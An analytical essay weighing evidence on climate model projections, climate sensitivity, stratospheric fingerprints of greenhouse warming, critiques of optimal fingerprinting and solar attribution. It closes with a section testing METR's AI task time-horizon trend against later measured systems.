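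McKitrick's statistical objection is that each year's increase in forcing raises its level permanently, whereas his tests indicated that temperature fluctuates around a steady trend. Regressing one on the other may therefore make the estimate look far more precise than it is. When he instead related yearly changes in temperature to yearly changes in forcing, the confidence intervals for the observed TCR included negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the periods were too short to estimate the TCR.

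The warning about precision is reasonable, but using yearly changes instead discards most of the evidence, as McKitrick partly concedes. Forcing that grows by 0.04 W/m² a year warms the planet by about 0.02°C a year, while weather can easily move the annual average by 0.1°C. Yearly changes would therefore give very wide intervals even if temperature depended on forcing exactly as the models assume. A later preprint by McKitrick (2023) weakens the original objection by developing the hypothesis that temperature combines a drifting part, caused by forcing, with short-lived weather noise that misleads the statistical tests.

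McKitrick's other evidence is a lower estimate of sensitivity by Lewis and the climate scientist Judith Curry. They used nearly the same ratio as Hausfather and colleagues, but compared 1869–1882 with 2007–2016. This gave a TCR of 1.20°C, or 1.33°C with a temperature record that fills in missing regions (Lewis 2018). The median for CMIP5, the generation of climate models before CMIP6, was 1.8°C. More than half of the 31 models they examined had a TCR above their 95% limit of 1.9°C.

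The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A TCR of 1.8°C is about 35% higher than 1.33°C, and at least one model with a larger error passed the consistency test. Hausfather and colleagues' evidence that the old projections were useful therefore doesn't show that Lewis and Curry are wrong.

In their published reply to Lewis and Curry, *Comment on "The Impact of Recent Forcing and Ocean Heat Uptake Data"*, Cowtan and Jacobs (2020) point out that 19th-century sailors measured sea temperature with buckets, first of wood and later of canvas, and that the corrections for this are uncertain. The comparison between observations and models also depends on the early period chosen. From 1861–1880 to 1998–2017, observed sea temperatures rose 0.92 times as much as in the CMIP5 models. Starting from 1901–1920 instead, they rose 1.21 times as much.

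Using the whole record from 1861 to 2017 makes the result less sensitive to the starting date. Observed sea temperatures rose 0.90 times as much as the models' air temperatures over the ocean. They rose 1.03 times as much as the models' sea temperatures, which is the fairer comparison. On land the ratio was 1.11. Cowtan and Jacobs concluded that current data do not show the models warming faster than the real world.

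However, this result covers only the outcome, so it has the same weakness as the temperature scores of the 1970s models. A CMIP5 model could match past warming by combining a response that is too strong with forcing that is too weak. Lewis notes that the forcing in the models' historical runs varies between models and is not known. In their rejoinder, *Comment by Cowtan & Jacobs on Lewis & Curry 2018 and Reply* (2019), Lewis and Curry therefore compare the ratio of modelled to observed warming with the ratio that the different TCRs and forcings would predict. Cowtan and Jacobs list differences in forcing among the possible explanations for the gap.

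Lewis and Curry's method also has an omission, because it assumes that the climate's feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming, stay constant. This matters most for equilibrium sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled CO2, which they put at 1.50°C to 1.66°C. Two studies found that allowing for changing feedbacks raised the models' equilibrium sensitivity by about 30% compared with estimates made in Lewis and Curry's way. Lewis and Curry recalculated the difference as under 10%, which would raise their own figure to 1.76°C. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, argued that a wider set of evidence probably rules out values below 2°C. Other researchers have argued that the low estimates partly reflect the pattern of sea surface warming. In a separate article, Lewis (2018) replied that the apparent effect of this pattern may instead come from models that misrepresent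 past forcing or the climate's response to it, or from errors in the ocean data. Neither side can settle this dispute over the size of the response by showing that a projection matched observed temperatures.

### The slow warming of 1998–2012

Between about 1998 and 2012 the planet warmed more slowly than the CMIP5 models had projected, and critics took this as evidence that the models were too sensitive. The modellers had used estimates of actual external influences only up to 2000 or 2005, and assumed scenarios for later years.

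*Reconciling warming trends* (Schmidt, Shindell and Tsigaridis, 2014) updated those inputs. It found that the runs had too much cooling from Pinatubo in 1991–1993, which lowered the models' temperatures just before the disputed period. From about 1998, the runs had too little cooling from volcanoes, human-made aerosols and the Sun. The critics were partly right, because some of the models' inputs were wrong.

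| Influence | What was wrong in the CMIP5 runs | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Too much cooling from Pinatubo, too little from later eruptions | Wrong path for an included driver |
| The Sun | Too little cooling during an unusually long and weak solar minimum | Wrong path for an included driver |
| Nitrate aerosol | Only two models included it | Omitted driver in the other models |
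| El Niño | Models generate such events, but not on the real dates | Internal variability |

Nitrate aerosol, which forms from agricultural and urban emissions, is the clearest omission. EGU's *Polluting the Internet* (2014), a blog post on the study, notes that adding it to all the models would bring them closer to the observed trend.

The error in volcanic inputs has the best independent support. *Volcanic contribution to decadal changes in tropospheric temperature* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2014) examined 17 small eruptions after 1999. Each had at most about a tenth of Pinatubo's effect on the stratosphere, but together they increased the amount of sunlight-blocking aerosol there by 4% to 7% a year from 2000 to 2009. More realistic volcanic inputs closed only a small part of the gap between modelled and observed trends in the lower atmosphere, up to 15%, with large uncertainty.

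The rival explanation is that the Pacific Ocean temporarily held surface temperatures down. Modellers average many runs, each with El Niño events at different times, so these fluctuations largely cancel out. The real climate followed only one sequence, which happened to begin with a strong El Niño and continue with cooler conditions. If this explains the gap between modelled and observed warming, the models' forcing and their response to it could both have been correct.

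Schmidt and colleagues also accounted for El Niño, by estimating how temperature varied with an El Niño index. With all the adjustments, they could "almost completely reconcile" the models with observations. They admitted, however, that it is "inherently unsatisfying to find model–data agreement only with the benefit of hindsight" (quoted in Sou, 2014, *Gavin Schmidt & Co have been reconciling climate models and surface temperature*). Huber and Knutti (2014) made a similar adjustment that also allowed for biases in the temperature measurements.

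The evidence suggests that both forcing and the ocean contributed to the slowdown, but it does not establish how much each contributed. Hansen and two colleagues reached the same view in a January 2014 update quoted by Skeptical Science. They called the forcing from aerosols in the lower atmosphere "highly uncertain and unmeasured". Santer et al. (2017) also attributed the slowdown to a combination of the two, and confirmed that the models' inputs had underestimated several cooling influences.

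All these studies warrant caution because, once models have run too warm, researchers have a strong incentive to look for missing cooling influences and less reason to look for missing warming ones. Even if every error they find is real, the total correction may be too large.

A forecast offers some protection against this. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2014 that significant warming would probably resume when the cooling influences stopped coinciding, and it did. McKitrick calculated that the observed trend for 2001–2017 was 0.17°C a decade, the same as in the IPCC's 2001 projection. This counts against the view that the slowdown had exposed a large error in the models' response. But it can't show how much of the slowdown came from forcing, because the ocean explanation also implied that warming would return.

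### When a correction becomes an excuse

Whether it is fair to correct a model's inputs depends partly on the claim being tested. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in 2008 that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but that the projections had still overshot. Later results are compatible with both points. A test of whether Hansen's model responds correctly to greenhouse gases should use corrected inputs. But anyone who planned sea defences in 1990 from the IPCC's central projection also needed the forcing to be right, and for that purpose the projection failed, because it overestimated the growth in forcing by 55%.

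Repeated input errors in the same direction deserve particular attention. Most of the old projections overestimated future CO2, some by as much as 40 parts per million. McKitrick makes a good case that the IPCC and others chose and presented scenarios badly, even if the climate models were not to blame. A forecaster who corrects the inputs after every miss but chooses the next set in the same way will keep misleading users.

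Evaluators can also make this correction only for drivers that the model takes as inputs. Pollution is an output of World3, so its modellers cannot replace a wrong pollution figure with the observed one and claim that the model has passed. An AI timeline model such as Bio Anchors, by contrast, takes spending on compute as an input, so evaluators can later replace the assumed figure with actual spending.

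Even for an external driver, the same correction rule must apply to successful and failed projections. Hausfather and colleagues did this when they corrected all 17 projections, which made Mitchell's look worse. If they had corrected only the projections that ran too warm, they would have found errors in the inputs but missed the cases where those errors cancelled errors in the model.

The most important safeguard is to measure the inputs independently of the outcome. Suppose a model predicts 0.6°C of warming for each W/m² of forcing, and the planet warms by 0.3°C. An analyst who doesn't know the actual forcing could divide 0.3 by 0.6, conclude that the forcing was 0.5 W/m², and put that figure into the model. The model would then reproduce the observed warming perfectly, but so would a model with half or twice the response if its forcing were inferred the same way. Adjusting for El Niño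 can introduce the same circularity. An index based on air pressure, like the one McKitrick used, is safer than one that includes sea temperatures, because sea temperatures are part of the outcome.

Input estimates vary in how independent they are of climate models. Lewis acknowledges that none of the forcing estimates in his work with Curry is fully independent of them, but argues that the models' sensitivity has little effect on the estimates. Analysts can check volcanic aerosol against satellite measurements of how much light it blocks, and CO2 against air samples. They have much weaker checks on the cooling from industrial aerosols, so a correction that relies mainly on estimates of that cooling should widen a projection's margin of error more than it improves its score.

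## Fingerprints and the dispute over the Sun

Input correction tests whether a model responded correctly to a known change in forcing, but it does not show which driver caused the warming. Hausfather and colleagues compared temperature with human-caused forcing alone. People who think the Sun caused much of the warming will object that this comparison assumes that human activity caused it. Researchers can answer the objection by looking for a fingerprint, a pattern that greenhouse gases should produce and the Sun should not.

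### Why one temperature curve cannot decide

Suppose that the lower atmosphere warmed by 0.6°C while both the CO2 concentration and the Sun's output rose. If g is the warming from greenhouse gases and s is the warming from the Sun, the temperature record shows only that

g + s = 0.6

The temperature curve alone cannot show whether greenhouse gases caused all of the warming, none of it or some share in between. More accurate thermometers would not help, because greenhouse gases and solar output rose together and the curve shows only their combined effect.

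A second measurement helps if the drivers affect it differently, as they do temperature high in the atmosphere. The stratosphere, which extends to about 50 km above the ground, gets much of its heat from ozone that absorbs ultraviolet sunlight. A brighter Sun should therefore warm both the stratosphere and the troposphere, the layer below it. Extra CO2 warms the troposphere by trapping heat, but in the stratosphere it mainly radiates more heat to space, which cools the air there.

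Suppose, for simplicity, that the Sun warms both layers equally, and that greenhouse gases cool the upper layer by 2°C for every degree by which they warm the lower one. If the upper layer has cooled by 0.9°C, then

−2g + s = −0.9

Together the two equations give g = 0.5 and s = 0.1. A brighter Sun cannot be the only cause, however strong its effect, because it would have warmed the upper layer.

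Basic physics is enough to rule out the Sun as the only cause, but the exact split is less certain because it depends on the ratio of cooling above to warming below that the model assumes for greenhouse gases. If they cool the upper layer by only 1.5°C per degree of warming below, the same observations give g = 0.6 and s = 0. If the ratio is 3, they give g = 0.375 and s = 0.225. Estimating the Sun's share therefore requires a model with the right ratio.

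The climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted the greenhouse pattern in 1967. They used a simple model and doubled CO2 from 150 to 300 parts per million, then to 600. In the model, the troposphere warmed and the stratosphere cooled, more so at greater heights. They had no satellite record to fit, so later measurements provided an out-of-sample test.

### The satellite evidence

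Earlier fingerprint studies stopped at an altitude of about 25 km, below the region where CO2 should have its largest effect on temperature. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to about 50 km, using satellite data for 1986–2022 on six layers centred at heights from 3 to 45 km.

Their fingerprint was the expected change at each latitude and height, averaged across 32 simulations of recent climate from nine CMIP6 models. For each year, they calculated a single number for how closely the observed pattern resembled the fingerprint. The signal was the trend in that number.

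To find out how large a trend could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation on control runs, in which the external influences on the climate never change. Any trend in a control run comes from internal variability, such as El Niño. The runs covered 4,050 simulated years, which gave 109 separate periods of 37 years. They used the standard deviation of the trends across these periods as the measure of noise. A signal more than three times the noise is unlikely to come from internal variability alone.

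| Layers included | Approximate heights | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1986–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Troposphere | 3 and 6 km | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere | 3 to 19 km | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All six layers | 3 to 45 km | 37.3 to 38.7 |
| Middle and upper stratosphere only | 30 to 45 km | 49.3 |

Adding the higher layers raised the ratio about fivefold. The middle and upper stratosphere cooled by 1 to 2°C, and its temperature varies little from decade to decade. The pattern of the variability also differs from the fingerprint. Internal fluctuations warm some latitudes while cooling others, whereas the fingerprint has the same sign at every latitude within a layer.

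The ratio of 38 compares the signal with internal variability, not with the Sun's effect. The case against the Sun rests on the direction of the change in the stratosphere, which cooled over the 37 years of satellite data. The same data contain a solar signal of roughly 11 years, the length of the sunspot cycle, so the instruments can detect the Sun's effect at these heights.

Ozone loss is a more serious rival explanation, because it also cools the stratosphere. In the simulations, the stratosphere cooled more in 1975–1999, when CO2 was rising and ozone was falling, than in 2000–2024, when ozone was recovering. But it still cooled in the later period, which ozone recovery can't explain. Ozone loss is also mostly human-made, so mistaking its effect for that of CO2 would change the estimate of how much greenhouse gases contributed, but not the conclusion that people changed the atmosphere's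 temperature.

The lower stratosphere is the least useful layer for identifying CO2. UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling* explains that ozone loss and later recovery made the effect of CO2 hard to isolate there. Ladstädter, Steiner and Gleisner (2023), in *Resolving the 21st century temperature trends of the upper troposphere–lower stratosphere*, found that 21st-century warming extended into the lower stratosphere over the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. The rule of "warm below, cool above" therefore needs to specify a height.

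Santer and colleagues report two weaknesses in their study. First, the models cooled the middle and upper stratosphere significantly more than the satellites observed, and warmed the troposphere too much. The researchers think errors in the models' forcing are a more plausible cause of the excess cooling than internal variability. Second, the three satellite datasets they compared all use the same record for the upper layers, because only one group produces maps of those temperatures, so an error in that record would affect all three.

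They also tested whether the result depended on the large global averages. They could still identify the fingerprint after removing the average change of the whole stratosphere and that of the whole troposphere. When they removed the average of each layer separately, which erases most of the contrast between heights, the signal-to-noise ratio fell markedly. The evidence therefore comes largely from the vertical pattern.

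A further test may come if countries cut emissions sharply. Surface temperature responds slowly, and natural fluctuations obscure its trend. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* therefore looks in the stratosphere for the first signs that the cuts are working. If CO2 is the main cause of the cooling there, the cooling should weaken soon after CO2 stops rising.

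### Observations as a sum of patterns

The satellite study shows that a human fingerprint is present, but not how much each driver contributed. For that, climate scientists use a regression known as optimal fingerprinting. According to Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, most studies of climate trends use some variant of this method, which the physicist Klaus Hasselmann began to develop in the 1970s. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, cast it in the form that later researchers adopted:

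y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + v

Here y is the list of observed changes at different places, heights or times. Each x is the pattern that a climate model produces when it runs with one driver or group of drivers, such as greenhouse gases. Each β is an unknown scaling factor, and v is natural variability.

A factor of 0 means the observations contain no trace of the pattern, and a factor of 1 means the pattern is present at the strength the model predicted. Researchers say they have detected a driver when the confidence interval for its factor excludes 0. If the interval also includes 1, the model's response is consistent with the observations. A factor of 0.7 would mean the model responds too strongly. The method can correct the strength of a model's response, but it relies on the model for the shape of the pattern.

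The regression gives less weight to measurements that fluctuate a lot. If natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.3°C in the Arctic and 0.1°C in the tropics, a misfit of 0.3°C in the Arctic counts no more than one of 0.1°C in the tropics. The full method also allows for places that vary together, as when El Niño warms much of the tropics at once. It chooses the factors that minimise

(y − Xβ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − Xβ)

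where X contains the patterns side by side and C, the covariance matrix, records how much each measurement varies and how closely it varies with the others.

The observed record is too short, and too affected by the drivers themselves, to supply C, so researchers estimate it from a control run. But climate models tend to have too little variability at small scales, so the weighting can rely heavily on details that only look steady because the model is deficient. Allen and Tett therefore used only the broad features for which the model's variability "cannot be shown to be deficient", and devised the residual consistency test to check for this.

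The test compares the residuals, which are what remains after the fit, with the fluctuations in a control run. The two should be about the same size if the patterns are complete and the model's variability is realistic. Much larger residuals mean something is wrong, such as a missing driver, a pattern with the wrong shape or too little variability in the model.

Allen and Tett applied the method to the vertical temperature pattern recorded by weather balloons. They detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined effect of sulphate aerosols and ozone loss was less clear. Their scaling factor implied a climate sensitivity between 1.2°C and 3.4°C, assuming that the model responds at the right speed and that feedbacks are linear. The range is wide because detecting a driver by regression takes much less data than estimating its strength precisely.

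### A missing driver that passes the test

A small example shows what the residual test can detect. Suppose there are four measurements, each with independent natural variability of 0.1°C, and the regression includes a greenhouse pattern and a solar pattern. The regression includes every driver of the real climate in case A but leaves one out in cases B and C.

| Change in °C | Greenhouse pattern | Solar pattern | Observed, case A | Observed, case B | Observed, case C |
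|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere, tropics | +1 | +1 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Lower atmosphere, Arctic | +2 | +1 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Upper atmosphere, tropics | −2 | +1 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −2.5 |
| Upper atmosphere, Arctic | −1 | +1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Greenhouse factor | | | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Solar factor | | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Residual score | | | 1.4 | 49.4 | 1.4 |

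The residual score is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of 0.01. With four measurements and two factors, it should be about 2, and a value above 6 is a warning at the usual 5% level. The margin of error is about 0.06 for the greenhouse factor and about 0.10 for the solar factor. In case A, the regression therefore detects a greenhouse gas effect of about the predicted strength but no clear solar effect.

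The missing driver in case B warms two of the four places by 0.3°C and cools the other two by the same amount. Neither included pattern can reproduce that, so the score jumps to 49.4 and the test detects the omission. In this example, the omission happens not to change the factors.

In case C, the missing driver has the same pattern as greenhouse gases, at 0.3 times the strength. The regression assigns its whole effect to greenhouse gases, and the residual score doesn't change. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier, with patterns in place of time series. The factor of 1.26 is at least a sign that the model's response is too weak. But if the true effect of greenhouse gases were only 0.66 of the predicted strength, the missing driver would raise the factor to 0.96, and the results would be identical to those in case A.

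Most real omissions would fall between these two cases. The included patterns absorb the part of the missing driver that resembles them, and the test can detect the rest only if it is large compared with natural variability.

The choice of measurements therefore matters more than the test. With only the two lower-atmosphere measurements, two factors could fit any observations perfectly, leaving no residuals. Adding upper-atmosphere measurements leaves far fewer candidates for the missing driver, because it would have to cool the stratosphere while warming the surface.

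### McKitrick's case against the regression

McKitrick, who also criticised Hausfather and colleagues' tests, published a critique of Allen and Tett's method in *Climate Dynamics* in 2021. The Gauss–Markov theorem gives the conditions under which a regression's estimates are unbiased and as precise as any linear method allows. McKitrick explains in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* that two of the conditions are that the errors have the same variance everywhere and that they have no systematic relation to the explanatory variables. Allen and Tett designed their weighting to satisfy the first condition but did not mention the second.

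The second condition matters more here, because a missing driver that resembles an included pattern violates it. McKitrick says that researchers in the field never tested for such violations. In an early draft, he ran such regressions with nine climate models. He reports that the regressions routinely failed standard tests, and that the greenhouse signal was no longer detectable when he applied standard remedies. The *Journal of Climate* rejected the draft after one reviewer and the editor objected to his alternative method, and he then published only the theoretical part. The claim that the signal disappears therefore has much weaker support than the criticism of the theorem.

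He also objects to the residual test because Allen and Tett never wrote its null hypothesis in mathematical form, so a pass has no clear meaning. He describes a case in which the estimates are biased but the test never fails, and Case C illustrates the same problem. He is right on this point, and a pass does not prove that no driver is missing.

Another objection is that the method is circular. The weights come from a climate model that already assumes greenhouse gases have a strong effect, so McKitrick argues that researchers cannot use them to test the hypothesis that greenhouse gases have no effect. This objection is less convincing, because greenhouse gases stay constant during a control run and its fluctuations contain no greenhouse warming. The more serious risk is that the model underestimates natural variability, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

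Myles Allen replied that later methods had superseded the 1999 version, and compared the critique to finding a fault in a Model T Ford. This reply answers the critique only if the newer methods fixed the fault. McKitrick says they did not fix it, because they changed how researchers calculate the weights or handle noise but still did not test for missing drivers.

A 2022 review by Hanyue Chen and other statisticians gave a more detailed answer. It found that the method survives much of the criticism if the control run is independent of the observations and provides a consistent estimate of the residual covariance, meaning one that approaches the true value as the data increase. If the covariance estimate is not consistent, the method's own estimates are still unbiased and consistent under routine conditions but are no longer the most precise available. The review also found the residual test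 valid for checking whether simulated and observed variability agree. In *Climate attribution method overstates "fingerprints" of external forcing*, McKitrick calls the review a partial response.

The description is fair. The review answers the criticism that the weighting makes the results meaningless, and it gives the residual test a definite purpose. But if a missing driver resembles an included one, the regression can be wrong whatever weights are used, so researchers still need physical reasons to rule such drivers out.

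### Noise in the simulated patterns

The patterns in the regression contain noise too, because each simulation has its own natural fluctuations. With a single pattern, this noise pushes the scaling factor towards zero. Suppose the true factor is 1 and the noise in one simulation has the same variance as the pattern. An ordinary regression then returns about 0.5. Averaging four simulations raises the result to 0.8, and averaging fifty raises it to 0.98.

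The standard remedy, proposed by Allen and Stott in *Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I* (2003), is total least squares, a regression that allows for errors in the simulated patterns as well as in the observations. Ignoring the errors in the simulated patterns also makes the margin of error too narrow. In their example, the observed trend is 2 units, the average of four simulations has a trend of 1 unit, and natural variability in a single trend has a standard deviation of 1. The older method puts the chance that the true ratio of observed to simulated trend exceeds 4.5 at under 1%, but the chance is about 13% when the noise in the simulations is included. The older method would therefore almost rule out a large underestimate by the model, even though the data are consistent with one.

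McKitrick argues that total least squares often replaces a downward bias with an upward one that can be as large or larger. He tested the method on artificial data for 200 locations, where the right answer was known, and repeated each experiment 20,000 times. The method was unbiased when no driver was missing and the noise in the patterns matched the noise in the observations. But he reports that its estimates were too high when a driver was missing and the true factor was above zero, even if the missing driver was unrelated to the included ones.

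In a later experiment, McKitrick found that total least squares can return a large positive factor when the true factor is zero. This can happen when the human and natural patterns are negatively correlated, as they were in all the CMIP5 simulations he examined, with an average correlation of −0.6. He recommends instrumental variables, a method economists use for the same problem.

Referees at climate journals replied that total least squares is reliable if researchers know the ratio of the two noise levels, and that researchers do know it. Averaging n simulations divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so for four simulations the ratio is one half. McKitrick answers that this holds only if a single simulation is exactly as noisy as the real climate. Allen and Stott state that assumption openly, and researchers can only roughly check it against observed variability.

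Much of this dispute becomes unimportant when many simulations are available, because averaging them removes most of the noise that total least squares is meant to handle. Researchers can then also run an ordinary regression and check whether the result changes. McKitrick proposes a similar check, arguing that a detection is not robust if it appears only with total least squares. This rule is sensible for future studies, but the experiments with artificial data don't show how many published detections would fail it.

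Statisticians have continued to revise the method. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations* (accepted for publication in December 2024), Li, Wang and colleagues used a new estimator to address errors in the patterns, and again found a human effect on global warming. Researchers also widely use regularised optimal fingerprinting, which estimates the covariance matrix differently. *Human-induced temperature rise is driving Africa towards drought-prone climatic conditions* applied it to African temperatures with data from 22 models.

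### Which record of the Sun?

*How Much Has the Sun Influenced Northern Hemisphere Temperature Trends?* (Connolly, Soon and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known recent argument for a large solar role. It compared 16 estimates of how the Sun's output had changed since at least the 19th century with five temperature records for the Northern Hemisphere. Half of the estimates showed small changes and half showed large ones. The temperature records were based on rural weather stations, all stations, sea surface temperatures, tree rings and glacier lengths. The paper's argument did not use vertical patterns.

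The Sun explained anything from none of the recent warming to most of it, depending on the combination. Connolly and colleagues concluded that the IPCC had attributed the warming mainly to people too soon, before considering enough of the solar estimates. They also suspected that the growth of cities had exaggerated the warming in the standard temperature record.

Richardson and Benestad (2022) replied that the statistical method used by Connolly and colleagues favoured the Sun. The method first fitted temperature to the solar record alone, then fitted only the remainder to human forcing. If the two drivers rose together, fitting the solar record first attributes to the Sun any warming that either driver could explain.

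To calculate the size of this error, suppose that human forcing causes all the warming, with a true weight of 1, while the Sun has a weight of 0. Suppose also that both drivers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Fitting the Sun first gives it a weight of 0.8. Fitting the remainder to human forcing then gives human forcing a weight of only 0.36. A regression that includes both drivers at once gives the correct weights of 0 for the Sun and 1 for human forcing.

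Richardson and Benestad fitted both drivers together for one of the five temperature records and found that the warming was mainly human-caused. They also objected that many of the solar records were out of date. In 2023, Connolly and colleagues responded by fitting both drivers together for all five temperature records, now with 27 solar records, and reported the same wide range of results as before.

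The second study corrected the statistical mistake, but it still tried to separate two drivers with one temperature curve at a time. Some of the 27 solar records are likely to resemble the temperature curve by chance, a risk that Meese and Rogoff also ran with their hundreds of combinations of weights. The range of results shows that a regression on a single temperature curve cannot settle the dispute, though it doesn't show that every solar record is equally credible.

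It is better to choose between the records using measurements of the Sun that are independent of temperature. Satellites have measured the Sun's output since 1978, but most of the disagreement is about earlier years, for which researchers reconstruct output from sunspots and other indirect evidence. A gap between two satellite instruments from 1989 to 1991 also leaves some doubt about whether output rose slightly between the solar minima of 1986 and 1996.

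That doubt is too small to matter much for the warming since then. Human-caused forcing has grown by about 0.04 W/m² a year. Because the Earth is a sphere and reflects about 30% of sunlight, only 17.5% of any increase in the Sun's output counts as forcing. The Sun's output would have had to rise by about 0.23 W/m² a year to match the human contribution, or 8 W/m² between 1986 and 2022. The sunspot cycle changes the Sun's output by only about 1 W/m², so satellites would have detected such a rise.

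Supporters of a solar explanation can still argue that the warming is a delayed response to earlier brightening, or that the Sun acts indirectly, for example through clouds. A delayed response should fade over time, though, and an indirect effect would need its own evidence. Cloud changes could in principle warm the surface without warming the upper stratosphere, so the vertical pattern is weaker evidence against them than against direct heating by the Sun. But they would not explain why the upper stratosphere cooled.

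### What each objection affects

The criticisms of optimal fingerprinting do not apply equally to the vertical pattern.

| Objection | Scaling factors from the regression | Vertical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A missing driver resembles an included one | Can bias the factors without failing the residual test | Matters only if the driver also cools the upper stratosphere |
| Total least squares is biased | Can make the human contribution look too large | No effect, since Santer and colleagues did not use it |
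| Models underestimate natural variability | Makes the margins of error too narrow | Would need an error of more than tenfold to remove the signal |
| The solar record is wrong | Can change the Sun's estimated share | Does not change the expected direction of solar warming |
| The models' patterns have the wrong shape | Can bias the factors | Makes the greenhouse share uncertain, but not the sign of the change |

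Natural variability is the only statistical objection that could seriously affect both kinds of evidence. It is a real concern for surface temperature, where Sippel (2021) notes that the observed trend is only about twice the standard deviation of natural trends in some climate models with high variability. It would then be highly unlikely, but not impossible, for natural variability to explain a substantial part of the warming. The margin is much larger in the upper stratosphere, and Santer and colleagues found no evidence of an error large enough to support the objection there.

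The vertical pattern is therefore the stronger evidence that human activity changed the climate, while the regression is more useful for estimating how much of the surface warming humans caused. McKitrick's arguments are a good reason to be cautious about precise estimates of that share. They give little support to the view that human influence might be zero, because the vertical pattern does not depend on the statistical method he criticises.

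### The Department of Energy's review

These arguments entered US policy in July 2025, when the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Its authors were McKitrick, Judith Curry, John Christy, Roy Spencer and the physicist Steven Koonin. They argued that natural variability, limited data and faulty models make attribution uncertain, and that scientists may have underestimated the Sun's contribution to late 20th-century warming. They drew on McKitrick's criticisms of optimal fingerprinting and on Connolly and colleagues' comparison of solar records.

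More than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the department's authors of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it. Santer also objected to how the department's review presented his work on stratospheric cooling.

Later that month the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, which was not a point-by-point reply. It concluded that human emissions are the main cause of the long-term warming and that no known natural driver, including the Sun, can explain the observed changes.

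The department's authors reasonably argued that the statistics of attribution need better testing. Their claim about the Sun is harder to assess, because they said only that its contribution might be larger than scientists think. Raising the solar share from zero to 5% would make that statement true without changing the main conclusion.

Christy and Spencer also help produce one of the satellite records that Santer and colleagues analysed, and the human fingerprint was clear in that record too. To show that the Sun explains most of the recent warming, researchers would need a solar record that agrees with satellite measurements of solar output since 1978, and a mechanism that warms the surface while the upper stratosphere cools.

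## AI capability trends and the missing compute term

Climate scientists separated the Sun's influence from that of greenhouse gases by measuring the upper stratosphere. Researchers who study AI progress have no comparable measurement to separate the effects of compute, algorithms, spending and research staff, which all grew while METR collected its data.

### From test results to a trend

METR begins by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the task's length. They come to each task without background knowledge, so an employee who already knew the project would often be faster. An AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

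ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, a reflects how capable the system is, and b reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. With a = 6 and b = 1, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The formula does not include the time the AI system itself takes.

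METR then fitted an exponential trend to the horizons because linear and hyperbolic curves matched the data up to March 2025 less well. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Early data are a poor guide to where such a curve levels off, just as they are to World3's resource stock.

### The trend's record since February 2025

Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days can be tested against later systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's table (METR, January 2026). The forecasts below extend the trend from that point. The measured values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the same table. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

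| System | Release | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Interval (minutes) | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 214 | 117–480 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 320 | 170–729 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 191 | about 719 | 318–3,960 | 3.8 |

The trend was much better than a forecast of "no change", with a skill score of 0.73 measured in doublings. But all three of its forecasts were too low, by a factor of between two and four. They also overlap and share a starting date, so they amount to little more than a single trial.

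The comparison starts from one system instead of METR's fitted line, but starting from an older system makes the forecast error larger. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 would give a forecast of only 66 minutes for GPT-5.

METR also changed the tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 56, 138 and 289 minutes, and the trend would have missed by factors of 1.4 and 2.1. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note, estimates that the effect on recent systems was up to 20%, far too small to halve the January values.

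Uncertainty about the starting value is a more serious problem. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true value were 106, the forecasts would be 184, 264 and 338 minutes, all inside the intervals in the table. But the systems attempted largely the same tasks, so an error in a task's estimated length tends to change all their horizons by the same proportion.

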